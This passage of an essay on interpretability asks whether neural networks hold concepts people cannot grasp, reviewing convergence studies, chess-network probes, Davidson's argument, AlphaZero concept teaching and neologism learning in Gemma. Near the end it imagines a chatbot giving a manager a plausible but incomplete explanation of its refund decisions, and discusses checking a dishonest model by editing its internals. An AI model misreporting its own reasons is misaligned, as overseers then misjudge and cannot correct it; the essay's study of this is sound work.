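- **Weak:** people can understand most of the important behaviour of such an intelligence.

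People may take as long as they need and use good explanations, memory devices and other tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments that the principle is true, and leave it to others to prove or refute it. They argue that interpretability research depends on at least the weak version being true, but this is not evidence that it is.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also leave the complexity class undefined. Until someone defines it, a defender of the principle can say that any incomprehensible network falls outside the class. They hope for a result like the one in computer science that any universal computer can simulate any other. However, simulation is not enough for understanding, since a person could carry out every calculation in a language model without knowing why the model gave its answer.

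The weak version also needs a measure of "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest using the share of variation in a network's behaviour that people can explain. This may be the wrong measure for safety, because people could explain almost all of a network's behaviour without explaining why it behaves dangerously in one conversation in a million.

### Why networks and people might share concepts

One argument for optimism is the researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the structure of the world makes some concepts more useful than others to any observer. For example, the molecules in a container of gas move so chaotically that, after a short time, a few quantities such as energy and volume carry nearly all the information anyone could use to predict what the gas will do. An alien or a computer would therefore have as much reason as a physicist to track them.

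Wentworth's mathematical version concerns a hidden quantity that relates several parts of a system. Take two distant samples of gas from a container at a steady temperature. The temperature meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once someone knows the temperature, the details of one sample say almost nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** someone could work out the temperature from either sample alone.

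Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell proved that two agents who predict the same data equally well can translate such quantities between their models, even if the models are otherwise very different. But the result covers only quantities that meet both conditions at least approximately, and it does not show that most of what a network represents meets them.

Researchers have also found similar features in different networks. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues reported curve detectors in several image classifiers, including some with different designs and one trained on photographs of places instead of objects. They called their evidence anecdotal. Amil Dravid and colleagues later identified "Rosetta Neurons", units that respond to similar visual concepts in a range of image models. These findings may overstate how similar the networks are, because people notice the features they recognise.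 Edges and curves are also efficient ways to describe almost any photograph, so finding them in many networks is weak evidence that networks share more abstract concepts.

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a more ambitious claim in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a common statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or something else. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. On this view, pictures and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so a network that learned enough from either would arrive at the same representation.

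### Tests of convergence

Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis with 1,024 pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that an image model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, and counted how many of the ten matched. The overlap was higher than the roughly 1% expected from unrelated models, and it rose as the language models got better.

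Part of the evidence for convergence came from the size of the networks. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examined centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure that compares the overall arrangement of inputs in two networks. It found that CKA gives higher scores to networks with more dimensions, even when they have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deep networks more chances to score highly by luck.

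To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and calculated the score again many times. They took the level τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, and computed

corrected score = (original score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if this was negative. For example, an original score of 0.40 becomes about 0.14 if τ is 0.30. Across 204 pairs of image and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction. For agreement about neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are.

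Even the agreement about neighbours seems to be coarse. In a set of only 1,024 pictures, two models may agree on a car's nearest neighbour because there are few other cars. With millions, the nearest neighbour may be a car seen from the same angle in an image model, but a caption about the same make of car in a language model. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, increased the number of pictures and captions to 15 million, and agreement between image and language models on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that learned from the same kind of data still agreed about as much as the set grew, so the test had not simply become too hard. Agreement between image and language models also held up when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set. Koepke and colleagues infer that the two kinds of model share broad categories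 but arrange things differently within them.

These results are compatible because they concern different standards of similarity. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) arrange the standards in a mathematical order and argue that earlier studies seemed to conflict because they had used different ones. Whether networks converge depends on how similar they must be to count as converging, and in what respect.

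Networks that represent a question similarly may still answer it in different ways. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 problems in mathematics, science and other subjects to language models from eight families. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity (CKA) between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong than on those that most got right, except in mathematics. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed at it must work similarly, though they admit that they thought of this explanation afterwards.

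Usama and Chang used CKA without Gröger and colleagues' correction, so their individual scores are unreliable. In their own comparison, networks with random weights scored higher (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). But the fall from 0.875 to 0.274 is hard to attribute to the number of dimensions, since that is normally the same in all of a language model's layers. The fall suggests that models are more alike in how they take in a question than how they produce an answer.

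### Convergence among networks and convergence with people

Perfect agreement among networks would not show that they share their concepts with people, because they could all converge on the same alien concept. To conclude that networks and people agree, a defender of the Platonic hypothesis has to add that people have converged on this representation too.

A simpler reason to expect some agreement between people and today's language and image models is that the models learn from text that people wrote and photographs that people took, usually of things that interested them. They would probably represent dogs and chairs even if these categories did not reflect divisions in nature. This helps anyone trying to understand such models, but it may not apply to networks that learn mostly from games, experiments or one another.

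Scientific data provide a partial test, because they contain less human description. According to Envisioning's *platonic representation hypothesis*, Sathya Edamadaka and colleagues compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins in 2025. The better models had similar representations of data that resembled their training data. On very different data, most models' representations lost much of their information. So representations converge outside everyday human subjects too, but the training data limit how far this extends.

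*Reality and Practice*, a 2026 paper, accepts that representations are converging, but points out that the mathematics only compares relations between inputs. In Huh and colleagues' analysis, networks converge on statistics about which observations occur together, and calling these statistics a representation of reality requires a further argument. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues that a shared internal structure does not determine what the structure represents. For example, 112 readings of the modular addition network's symbols fit exactly the same weights. Comparing two identical copies of that network would not reveal whether "5" meant 5 or 10.

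### Patterns that people cannot see

Image classifiers make some mistakes that no person would make. An attacker can make a classifier mistake a dog for a frog by changing the pixels of a photograph so slightly that it looks the same to a person. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT argued that classifiers make these mistakes because they respond to real patterns in the data, although many had thought the mistakes were meaningless flaws.

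Suppose a classifier has to sort photographs into two classes, with y = 1 for one class and y = −1 for the other. Let f(x) be how strongly some pattern is present in photograph x, adjusted so that its average is zero. The pattern is useful for telling the classes apart if

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

which means that, on average, f has the same sign as y. It is robust if it remains useful when an attacker makes the most harmful small change δ to each photograph:

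E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

The shape of a dog's head is a robust feature, because an attacker can't remove it without visibly changing the picture. Ilyas and colleagues thought that classifiers also relied on many useful patterns that were not robust.

To test whether a network can learn from patterns people cannot see, Ilyas and colleagues altered small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles so that a classifier would put them in a different class, then changed the labels to match. For example, they invisibly altered a photograph of a dog so that it would be classified as a frog, and labelled it "frog". To a person, the new collection looked like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. It got about 63% right, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, they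 altered and relabelled every dog as a "frog", every frog as a "horse", and so on, which made the visible shapes misleading. The network still got about 44% right, so it must have learned from the invisible patterns.

The result shows that a network can use patterns that predict what is in a photograph but that people do not notice. It also complicates the case for convergence, because the second network benefited from patterns that an attack on the first had brought out, so the two networks shared something that people lacked.

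But people can grasp a pattern that they cannot see. Many flowers have ultraviolet markings that are visible to bees but not to people, and botanists understand these markings well by photographing them with special cameras. Researchers can likewise measure the invisible patterns in photographs, and may one day describe them. Hewitt and colleagues, however, expect adversarial examples to persist and people to remain unable to reason about them.

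They give this as one reply to the view that people and machines will come to share all their concepts as models get larger. Its supporters can point out that the overlap has grown quickly, from models that could barely write a paragraph to ones that write poetry and computer code. Hewitt and colleagues answer that this was the easy part of the trend, because machines were learning to do things that people already did. Systems that go beyond human ability will probably widen the gap, since people by definition do not know how to do what these systems do.

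This is a good reason to expect more unfamiliar concepts, but it is weaker evidence for alien ones, because greater ability does not always require new concepts. A pocket calculator uses methods that schoolchildren know, yet it multiplies better than any mathematician. Hewitt and colleagues themselves think that people could learn many machine concepts if they had words for them.

### A chess network that seemed to lose human concepts

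Chess is useful for looking for foreign concepts because players have precise words for what they notice on a board. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. They looked in it for six human concepts, such as a knight outpost, where pawns protect a knight deep in enemy territory.

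For each concept, Lomasov and colleagues trained probes to tell chess positions that illustrate it from positions that do not. In layers 2 and 5 of the network's 18 layers, the best type of probe was up to about 85% accurate. By layer 15, accuracy was typically between 50% and 65%, compared with about 50% for guessing. They conclude that the early layers represent chess much as people do and that the later layers, which choose the move, drift towards "alien representations".

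They also tried Chess960, a version of chess where the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, so knowing standard openings doesn't help. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. The table shows how well the best type of probe, trained only on standard chess, did on both games.

| Concept | Accuracy on standard chess | Accuracy on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
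| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

Lomasov and colleagues think the network relied on memorised patterns instead of understanding the concepts. That may be right, since the network also plays Chess960 much worse than standard chess. But the probes were also trained only on standard positions, so some of the drop in probe accuracy could come from the probes failing to generalise.

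Similar doubts apply to the later layers. The network handles a position as a sequence of 79 symbols, with a separate activation for each. Two of the three types of probe read only the activation that the network uses to estimate how good a move is. If information about knights was elsewhere in the sequence by layer 15, these probes would miss it. The third type reads all 79 activations, but it first adds them using fixed weights, which could lose detail. It was only 57% to 67% accurate on standard chess in the main results, so its failure in the later layers is not very informative. All the probes also had few examples to learn from. The standard collection has 1,500 positions in total, while each activation has 1,024 numbers.

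Even a perfect probe might find less in the later layers simply because a network can use a concept and then discard it. Suppose a passenger tells the ferry company that the boat was late and then asks several questions about a dog, which gives the activation (3, 4, 8). The amount along the "delay" direction is 5, but the output score is 3 + 4 − 8 = −1, the same as for the message about buying a ticket. Nobody could tell from the score alone that this passenger's boat was late. Yet the score isn't alien, because anyone can explain it as a sum of three numbers.

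The later layers of the chess network may also represent human concepts that nobody tested, such as whether a move loses a rook. Lomasov and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so the probes' high accuracy in the early layers does not show that the network ever used the six concepts. The probes address only the first of Harding's three conditions, that the activation carries information about the property. The results show that these concepts are harder to detect in the later layers, but not what replaced them or whether people could understand it.

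### Davidson on untranslatable concepts

Some philosophers doubt that anything could have concepts completely different from ours. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, discusses the popular idea that different cultures or periods organise experience in ways that cannot be compared. He assumes that people have different conceptual schemes only if nobody can translate between their languages, and argues that we can't make sense of a wholly untranslatable language.

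If we could not translate any of an alien language, we would need some other reason to call it a language. One reason might be that it organises the world. Organising the world means sorting the things in it, just as organising a closet means arranging the shoes and shirts in it, and if we can pick out the same things, we can start translating. Another reason might be that the language fits the evidence. Davidson thinks that a theory which fits all possible evidence is true, so an alien scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable.

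He replies that we do not understand truth in a language apart from translation. Following the logician Alfred Tarski, he holds that an adequate account of truth for German, given in English, must use a translation of each German sentence to state when it is true. For example, "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining.

An intermediary would not help us show that a network has concepts we cannot grasp. Davidson imagines a speaker of Saturnian, which we can translate, who says they are translating Plutonian, which we cannot. We would then have to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian correctly. A researcher would have the same problem with a chatbot that said it had found an untranslatable concept in another network. Koepke and colleagues recall Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it, but Davidson would ask what reason we had to think the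 lion was talking.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who worry about alien concepts, assume that people and the network share many other concepts, so the argument about wholly untranslatable languages doesn't apply to their case. Davidson calls this a partial failure of translation. He accepts that one language may have a word with no equivalent in another, and says that we can make sense of the gap because we can translate the language around it. But he denies that we could ever be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts.

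Davidson's reason is the principle of charity, that interpreters have to assume agreement on most things before they can identify any disagreement. Even then, a disagreement may be about either beliefs or words, as when a speaker calls emeralds "blue". He thinks no general principle or evidence can force us to attribute such a difference to people's beliefs rather than their concepts.

This does not rule out a few concepts that people cannot grasp. Davidson sets aside cases in which translation works in only one direction, but those are the cases that matter here. A child cannot follow what an adult says about chess, even though the adult understands everything the child says about it. A sufficiently capable network might be in the adult's position.

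Davidson's argument also depends on how we recognise speakers. We have little reason to think that someone is saying anything until we can interpret some of it. But anyone can see that a chess network wins games, and researchers can intervene on the network to find which parts are responsible before anyone knows what those parts represent. Davidson might answer that a network without a language has no concepts. Researchers could then stop calling those parts concepts, but they still couldn't explain what the parts do.

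The larger difficulty is that people may be able to translate something they cannot understand. Edward uses the example of a child who knows every word that chess players use to explain a checkmate but still doesn't understand the explanation. The example is meant to defend Davidson against Nagel, who thought Davidson's view would limit reality to what people can conceive. Davidson can therefore hold that our language could express every truth and still accept that we cannot understand some of them.

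The same applies to networks. Researchers can translate any machine concept into arithmetic, because the weights determine exactly which inputs activate a feature. A definition might begin "multiply the first number by 0.31, add 0.07 times the second" and continue for several million terms. It would be accurate and use only concepts from school, yet nobody could grasp it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of an alien concept therefore makes most sense if "effectively untranslatable" means that no translation is short or orderly enough for a person to follow.

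On this reading, whether a concept is alien depends on how well people can compress its definition and on the time and tools they have. The modular addition network's weights also looked like meaningless numbers until researchers noticed the waves in them. A researcher can show that a concept is not alien by explaining it to someone who then uses it correctly, but it is much harder to show that a concept is alien, because a better explanation might succeed after others have failed.

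## Teaching machine concepts to people

Teaching a machine concept to someone is the most convincing way to show that it is not alien. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to do this with four of the world's best chess players. Other researchers want to invent words for machine concepts, or to have language models explain them in conversation. If any of this works, people and models may also acquire some of the shared practice they seem to lack.

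### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses the network to explore how the game might continue. Even so, according to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, probes can recover many human chess concepts from the network's activations. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not have.

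They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and includes nothing irrelevant, and they assume that AlphaZero represents each concept as a direction in its activations. To find one, they take a chess position and compare the line of play that the search prefers with a worse line that it considered. Every position along a line produces an activation. They then look for the simplest direction v that is stronger along the preferred line:

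minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|
such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and the worse line, and d is how many numbers each activation contains. A list of zeros would pass whatever the activations were, so we have to exclude it. Suppose the preferred line gives the activations (1, 4, 2) and (1, 5, 0), and the worse line gives (3, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 4). The direction (0, 1, 0) passes, because 4 is more than 1 and 5 is more than 2.

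Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. They ignore pairs of lines that are about equally good, since the choice between them may be arbitrary. They also add worse lines that branch off from the preferred one a few moves later, which rules out more directions.

Schut and colleagues searched layers 19 and 23, two late layers of AlphaZero's network. Lomasov and colleagues had trouble finding human concepts in the late layers of a different chess network, but Schut and colleagues looked there because the activations covered more independent directions for positions from AlphaZero's games than for positions from grandmasters' games. The counts were 8,269 versus 7,857 in layer 19 and 6,771 versus 6,544 in layer 23. The positions themselves were no more varied in AlphaZero's games, so the network seemed to be representing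 something extra about them.

### Choosing which concepts to teach

Many of the directions found this way represent familiar concepts or fit only the position they came from. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove these.

The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. For each direction, the researchers collected other positions in which it separates good lines from bad ones. Their student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in less than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. Fifty passes through a small collection of the right examples taught the student as much about a concept as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training would have. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

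The second filter tests whether the concept is new to people. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each direction from the k main directions in human games, and then from the k main directions in AlphaZero's games:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Together, the two filters would leave about 17 out of 1,000 candidates.

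Neither filter shows that people lack a concept and could learn it. The student was an earlier version of its teacher, so it was much better placed than a person to learn the concept. A concept can be rare in grandmasters' games because the right positions seldom come up, or because grandmasters know the idea and distrust it. Schut and colleagues accept that their concepts may be closely related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing a piece, and may differ only in when and how AlphaZero applies them.

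### Four world champions

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each of them studied three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each of three phases:

1. They looked for the best move in a set of positions.
2. They saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play.
3. They looked for the best move in new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

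Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles went together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The published table gives the last player's gain as 6 points, but that player's scores differ by 9. The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and did worse on 2.

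Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because four people are too few to support general conclusions. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores rose for 8 concepts, stayed level for 3 and fell for 2. If each concept counts as one observation, those results and that average imply a standard error of at least 0.3.

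A larger problem is that the study had no control group. In the second phase, the players saw that AlphaZero often did not choose the natural move. They may simply have learned to distrust natural moves, which would help with any puzzle of this kind. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that players at this level routinely look for surprising moves. That is plausible, but they could have tested it. They had trained the student network on random positions to separate the effect of a particular concept from that of studying AlphaZero in general. A second group of grandmasters could have studied random positions for the same reason, if enough players at that level had been available.

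### Using a concept without being able to state it

The players only had to find moves, so the results do not show whether any of them could have described the concepts. One player went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on a concept that Schut and colleagues illustrate with two puzzles.

In the first, the player moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero moved it to g5 instead, and retreated to e3 after Black attacked it by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop ended up on the same square, but the pawn's advance had left Black's king more exposed. AlphaZero could then give up its queen for a knight and a bishop. This is normally a bad trade, but it leaves White better off when the pawn is on h6, whereas White would be lost if the pawn had not moved.

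In the second puzzle, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare the sacrifice of a pawn near its own king. The player called the pawn advance "not natural".

Schut and colleagues describe the idea shared by the two puzzles as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, often by improving where the pieces stand. They admit that this may not fully capture the concept and that it is not obvious what the puzzles have in common. They also compared the direction with those for known concepts and found it connected with gaining space and recapturing pieces, but a strong player could have described many plans in these terms.

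If the player learned the concept, they probably learned it as a skill. On Strevens's account, people grasp a property to the extent that they can recognise its instances without help, so solving two of four new puzzles would suggest a partial grasp. Whether it amounts to more depends on whether the player was responding to the concept or to another pattern in the puzzles, and four puzzles are too few to tell.

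The study also did not create a shared practice around the new concepts. Each player studied different concepts, so no two players could discuss one they had both learned or correct each other's mistakes in applying it. AlphaZero supplied lines of play in advance and did not respond to the players' ideas. Schut and colleagues suggest letting future players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero would respond.

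### Inventing words

Chess players could learn from examples because they already had a notation, a tradition of studying puzzles and years of experience. People have no such preparation for most machine concepts. Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words for these concepts, and for human concepts that models do not yet follow well. They think this would help with three problems.

People and machines group things differently, so we need a way to refer to the machine's groupings. We also need to describe networks at a useful level of detail. A list of weights is too detailed to understand, while "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" is too vague to help much in predicting what it will do next. The words people adopt tend to fall between these extremes. Finally, researchers are more likely to see what they expect when labels are familiar. Calling the "sentiment neuron" concept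 sentiment-M, with M for machine, would have constantly reminded the researchers who found it that it might differ from sentiment.

Hewitt and colleagues defend coining new words against the objection that people can already describe anything with the words they have. They point out that we could also do without the word "house", but we would have to give a long description every time and could not form words like "houseboat". This is a good argument for naming concepts that people have begun to understand, but a weaker one for naming concepts they have not. If the shortest definition of a feature runs to several million terms, calling it "blick" makes it easier to mention but no easier to understand. Hewitt and colleagues accept that referring to a concept is not the same as understanding it, and say that a new word can succeed only if its meaning is close enough to what people already know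 for them to learn it.

Their method relies on how language models read. A model first looks up a list of numbers for each word, called the word's embedding, and then computes everything else from those lists. Researchers can therefore teach it a new word in the following way:

1. They add the word to the model's vocabulary, with an embedding that is random or copied from another word.
2. They write requests that contain the word, and pair each request with one answer that fits the intended concept and one that does not.
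3. They train the new embedding so that the model becomes more likely to give the fitting answers. Every other number in the model stays fixed.

Because nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

Hewitt and colleagues tried three words on Gemma, a language model from Google. The first was a new word that replaced "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". Gemma never met the length limits in their test when the request used "ensure", but it met them much more often with the new word.

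The second word was meant to elicit varied answers. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so a number chosen at random had only about a 20% chance of appearing even in 100 guesses. If Gemma had guessed at random, the chance would have been 69% after ten guesses. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

Both of these words teach the model a human concept, while the third, good-M, teaches people one of the model's concepts. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each request, and Hewitt and colleagues trained good-M on the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. They then asked for answers that were "extremely" good-M or "extremely not" good-M. For a tiramisu recipe, the first request produced an effusive recipe and the second a refusal on safety grounds. On average, Gemma scored the "extremely" good-M answers 3.8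 out of 5 and the "extremely not" good-M answers 3.2. The difference is small, partly because Gemma gives almost everything a 4, but a person could learn from the results that Gemma rates refusals poorly.

### Asking a model what a new word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) also asked the model what its new words meant. They had trained one word on single-sentence answers, using a small version of Gemma. When they asked Gemma for synonyms, its suggestions included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" then cut Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the answers of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym because English speakers don't use it to mean "brief".

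They turned this into a general test. They replace the new word in a request with the model's description of it, and measure how much of the same effect the description has:

effect = (score with the description − ordinary score) / (score of the training answers − ordinary score)

The training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" had (15.8 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9), or about 65%, of the full effect. For longer descriptions, the researchers asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had Gemini summarise its replies as an instruction. The table gives the effect for seven words.

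| The training answers | New word | Longer description | Best synonym tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Were short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Were a single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Often used the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattered the user | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refused to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Were wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |

Nobody had trained Gemma to describe these words, so it is surprising that the longer descriptions had 83% of the full effect on average. But the test shows only that a description produces the measured behaviour. The description of the last word tells the model to be unhelpful, misspell things, or reply with a random string of characters. Following it produces wrong answers more reliably than the training answers do. It would still mislead a person who wanted to know what the word meant, because someone can give a wrong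 answer in a fluent and helpful sentence.

Some of the success may also be due to Gemini. For "like", Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini relied on how often the word appeared in Gemma's replies, rather than on a description of the habit in them. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the research, Hewitt says that nobody yet knows when models can describe what they have learned in this way.

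The machine-only synonyms show that a common vocabulary does not guarantee a common language. Gemma has inherited plenty of evidence about how people use the English word "lack," yet it treats the word as a request for brevity. A person reading Gemma's list of synonyms would have had no reason to expect this. Plugging the word back in revealed the difference, much as testing a "coffee" feature on coffins reveals what it responds to.

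This method also works only for concepts that researchers have already captured in a set of examples. Natural language autoencoders do not have this restriction. They use one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from that description.

### Interpretability as a conversation

Unlike a list of puzzles or synonyms, a conversation could adapt to what a particular person does not understand. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that language models should take an active part in explaining themselves. They call a method agentic if the model helps without waiting for the right question, the explanation develops over several turns, and the model keeps track of what the person knows and is confused about. Meanwhile, the person comes to understand the model better. They contrast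 this with "inspective" methods, which examine the network's internal parts.

They compare this to teaching. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that people learn best from tasks that are slightly too hard for them alone but manageable with guidance. The AlphaZero study used world champions partly because they were the people most likely to be able to learn AlphaZero's concepts with guidance. A version of AlphaZero that could talk might find out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres, and choose puzzles accordingly. It could call the concept it was teaching "super_chess_37", and the player could ask questions about it.

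Kim and colleagues offer these as hypothetical examples and report no experiments. They suggest testing whether a person has learned a machine concept by asking them to predict how it applies to new cases. When the aim is to make the model behave better, they suggest checking whether its behaviour improves.

Ayonrinde (2025), in *Position*, also describes interpretability as two-way communication. On this view, a good explanation must be faithful to the network, understandable to the person who receives it, and effectively communicated. Ayonrinde argues that mechanistic interpretability has concentrated on faithfulness. When someone lacks the concepts to follow a faithful explanation, researchers usually look for a simpler one. Ayonrinde suggests using the network's own representations to teach the person new concepts instead.

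A correct account of a circuit may be understandable even if nobody understands it yet. Researchers may have explained it poorly, or their audience may not have learned enough to follow it. Similarly, mathematicians do not conclude that a theorem is incomprehensible because first-year students cannot follow the proof.

### A shared word or a control knob

Hewitt and colleagues describe variety as a "control knob" that users might want. One might say that all their new words are knobs. Each word's embedding is a list of numbers, and including the word in a request changes what the model computes, just as adding a direction to an activation does. On this view, the words' reliable effects don't show that people and the model share a concept, since a volume knob also reliably does what a radio's owner wants, and the owner doesn't share the concept of volume with the radio.

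The new words behave more like language than a knob does. Users can put "not" in front of good-M, although its training never included a negative. They can also combine words. Hewitt and colleagues trained three words together, for answers that were short, answers that contained numbers, and answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. When asked for all three at once, Gemma did moderately well, with a combined score of 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.39 when it had only a few examples.

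In Wittgenstein's game, the assistant who brings a slab doesn't have to say "slab". Gemma is in a similar position when it gives a "lack answer", because Hewitt and colleagues do not allow it to produce the new words. The builder's call is more than a control knob because the assistant can bring the wrong thing and the builder can object. Gemma has something like this during training, when every rejected answer changes the embedding slightly. But once training ends the word is fixed, and all the correction has gone from the researchers to the model.

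An exchange with the model also requires that the model's responses can correct the researcher. Good-M seems to allow this. If a researcher is sure that an answer is good-M and Gemma gives it 2 out of 5, the researcher is wrong, even if every colleague agrees with the researcher. So a model can supply a standard of correctness for what people say about it. But this doesn't by itself make the model a participant in a discussion, since a thermometer can also show that someone's guess about the temperature was wrong.

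A further difficulty is that Kim and colleagues define a machine concept as one whose application is determined by some function of the machine. Their examples range from "neuron 1383 fires" to whether the model would call an answer good. People can therefore misapply the concept, but the machine cannot. If Gemma scores an answer 4 today and 2 tomorrow, the answer is good-M today but not tomorrow. Wittgenstein's diary has the same problem, because whatever seems right to the writer is right. A person can learn the pattern in Gemma's scores, which may be valuable, but Gemma and the person are not both trying to get something right.

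Chess comes closer to a real exchange. If a player proposes a move and AlphaZero finds a reply that wins a rook, the player has a reason to give up the move without deferring to AlphaZero. The player could also show that AlphaZero was wrong by finding a better line and winning with it. But the rules of chess would settle who was right even if the two never interacted. Exchange therefore seems easiest to set up where people least need it to establish standards. They would need it more for a concept such as good-M, or a model's concept of lying, where there is no agreed way to settle a dispute.

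*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) takes it as a premise of interpretability that a model must agree with its user about the meaning of every concept in their common vocabulary. It adds that those concepts should fully determine the model's output. A ferry company could try to design a network like this, with one number for "the boat was late", another for "the passenger wants a refund", and a decision that depends on nothing else. This would make the network much easier to understand. But agreement here only requires the network's numbers to match what the clerks mean by the words, and engineers could arrange and check that without the network ever disputing a case. The premise is too strong as a general requirement for understanding networks, because researchers explained how a network does modular addition even though it shared no vocabulary with them.

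### When the teacher is wrong or dishonest

A model can be a poor teacher even if nothing in its training encourages it to mislead. Kim and colleagues compare models to native speakers, who produce grammatical sentences easily but often cannot explain the rules. A model may also have no information about why it does well on one task and badly on another. Kim and colleagues hope that people and models can work this out together, with the person proposing cases and the model showing what it would do. People would then learn mostly from the model's behaviour and treat its explanations as hypotheses.

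Keeping track of the listener carries a risk, because a model that can infer what confuses a person can also infer what would convince them, even if it is misleading. Suppose the ferry company replaces its network with a chatbot, and a manager asks it why some passengers get refund forms. The chatbot could answer "Because their boats were late," which is simple and fits what the manager already believes. If it also sends forms to anyone who threatens to complain publicly, the manager will be satisfied with the answer but wrong to think that late boats are the only reason.

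Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may not suit a model that deliberately misleads people, and they recommend inspective methods where safety is at stake. They also propose combining the two in what they call open-model surgery. Researchers would question a model while switching off or strengthening parts of it, as surgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain operations. This could expose some lies, because a dishonest model would have to keep its story consistent with changes that the researchers can see and it may not expect. It would work less well on a model that sincerely gives a wrong account of itself, since an honest mistake can be just as consistent.

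The AlphaZero study avoided much of this problem because it did not rely on verbal explanations from AlphaZero. The teaching material was a set of moves, and Schut and colleagues checked that it improved a student network before showing it to anyone. Researchers could likewise test whether a model's verbal explanations help a second model or a person with cases that the explanations did not mention.

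### Can two people have the same conversation?

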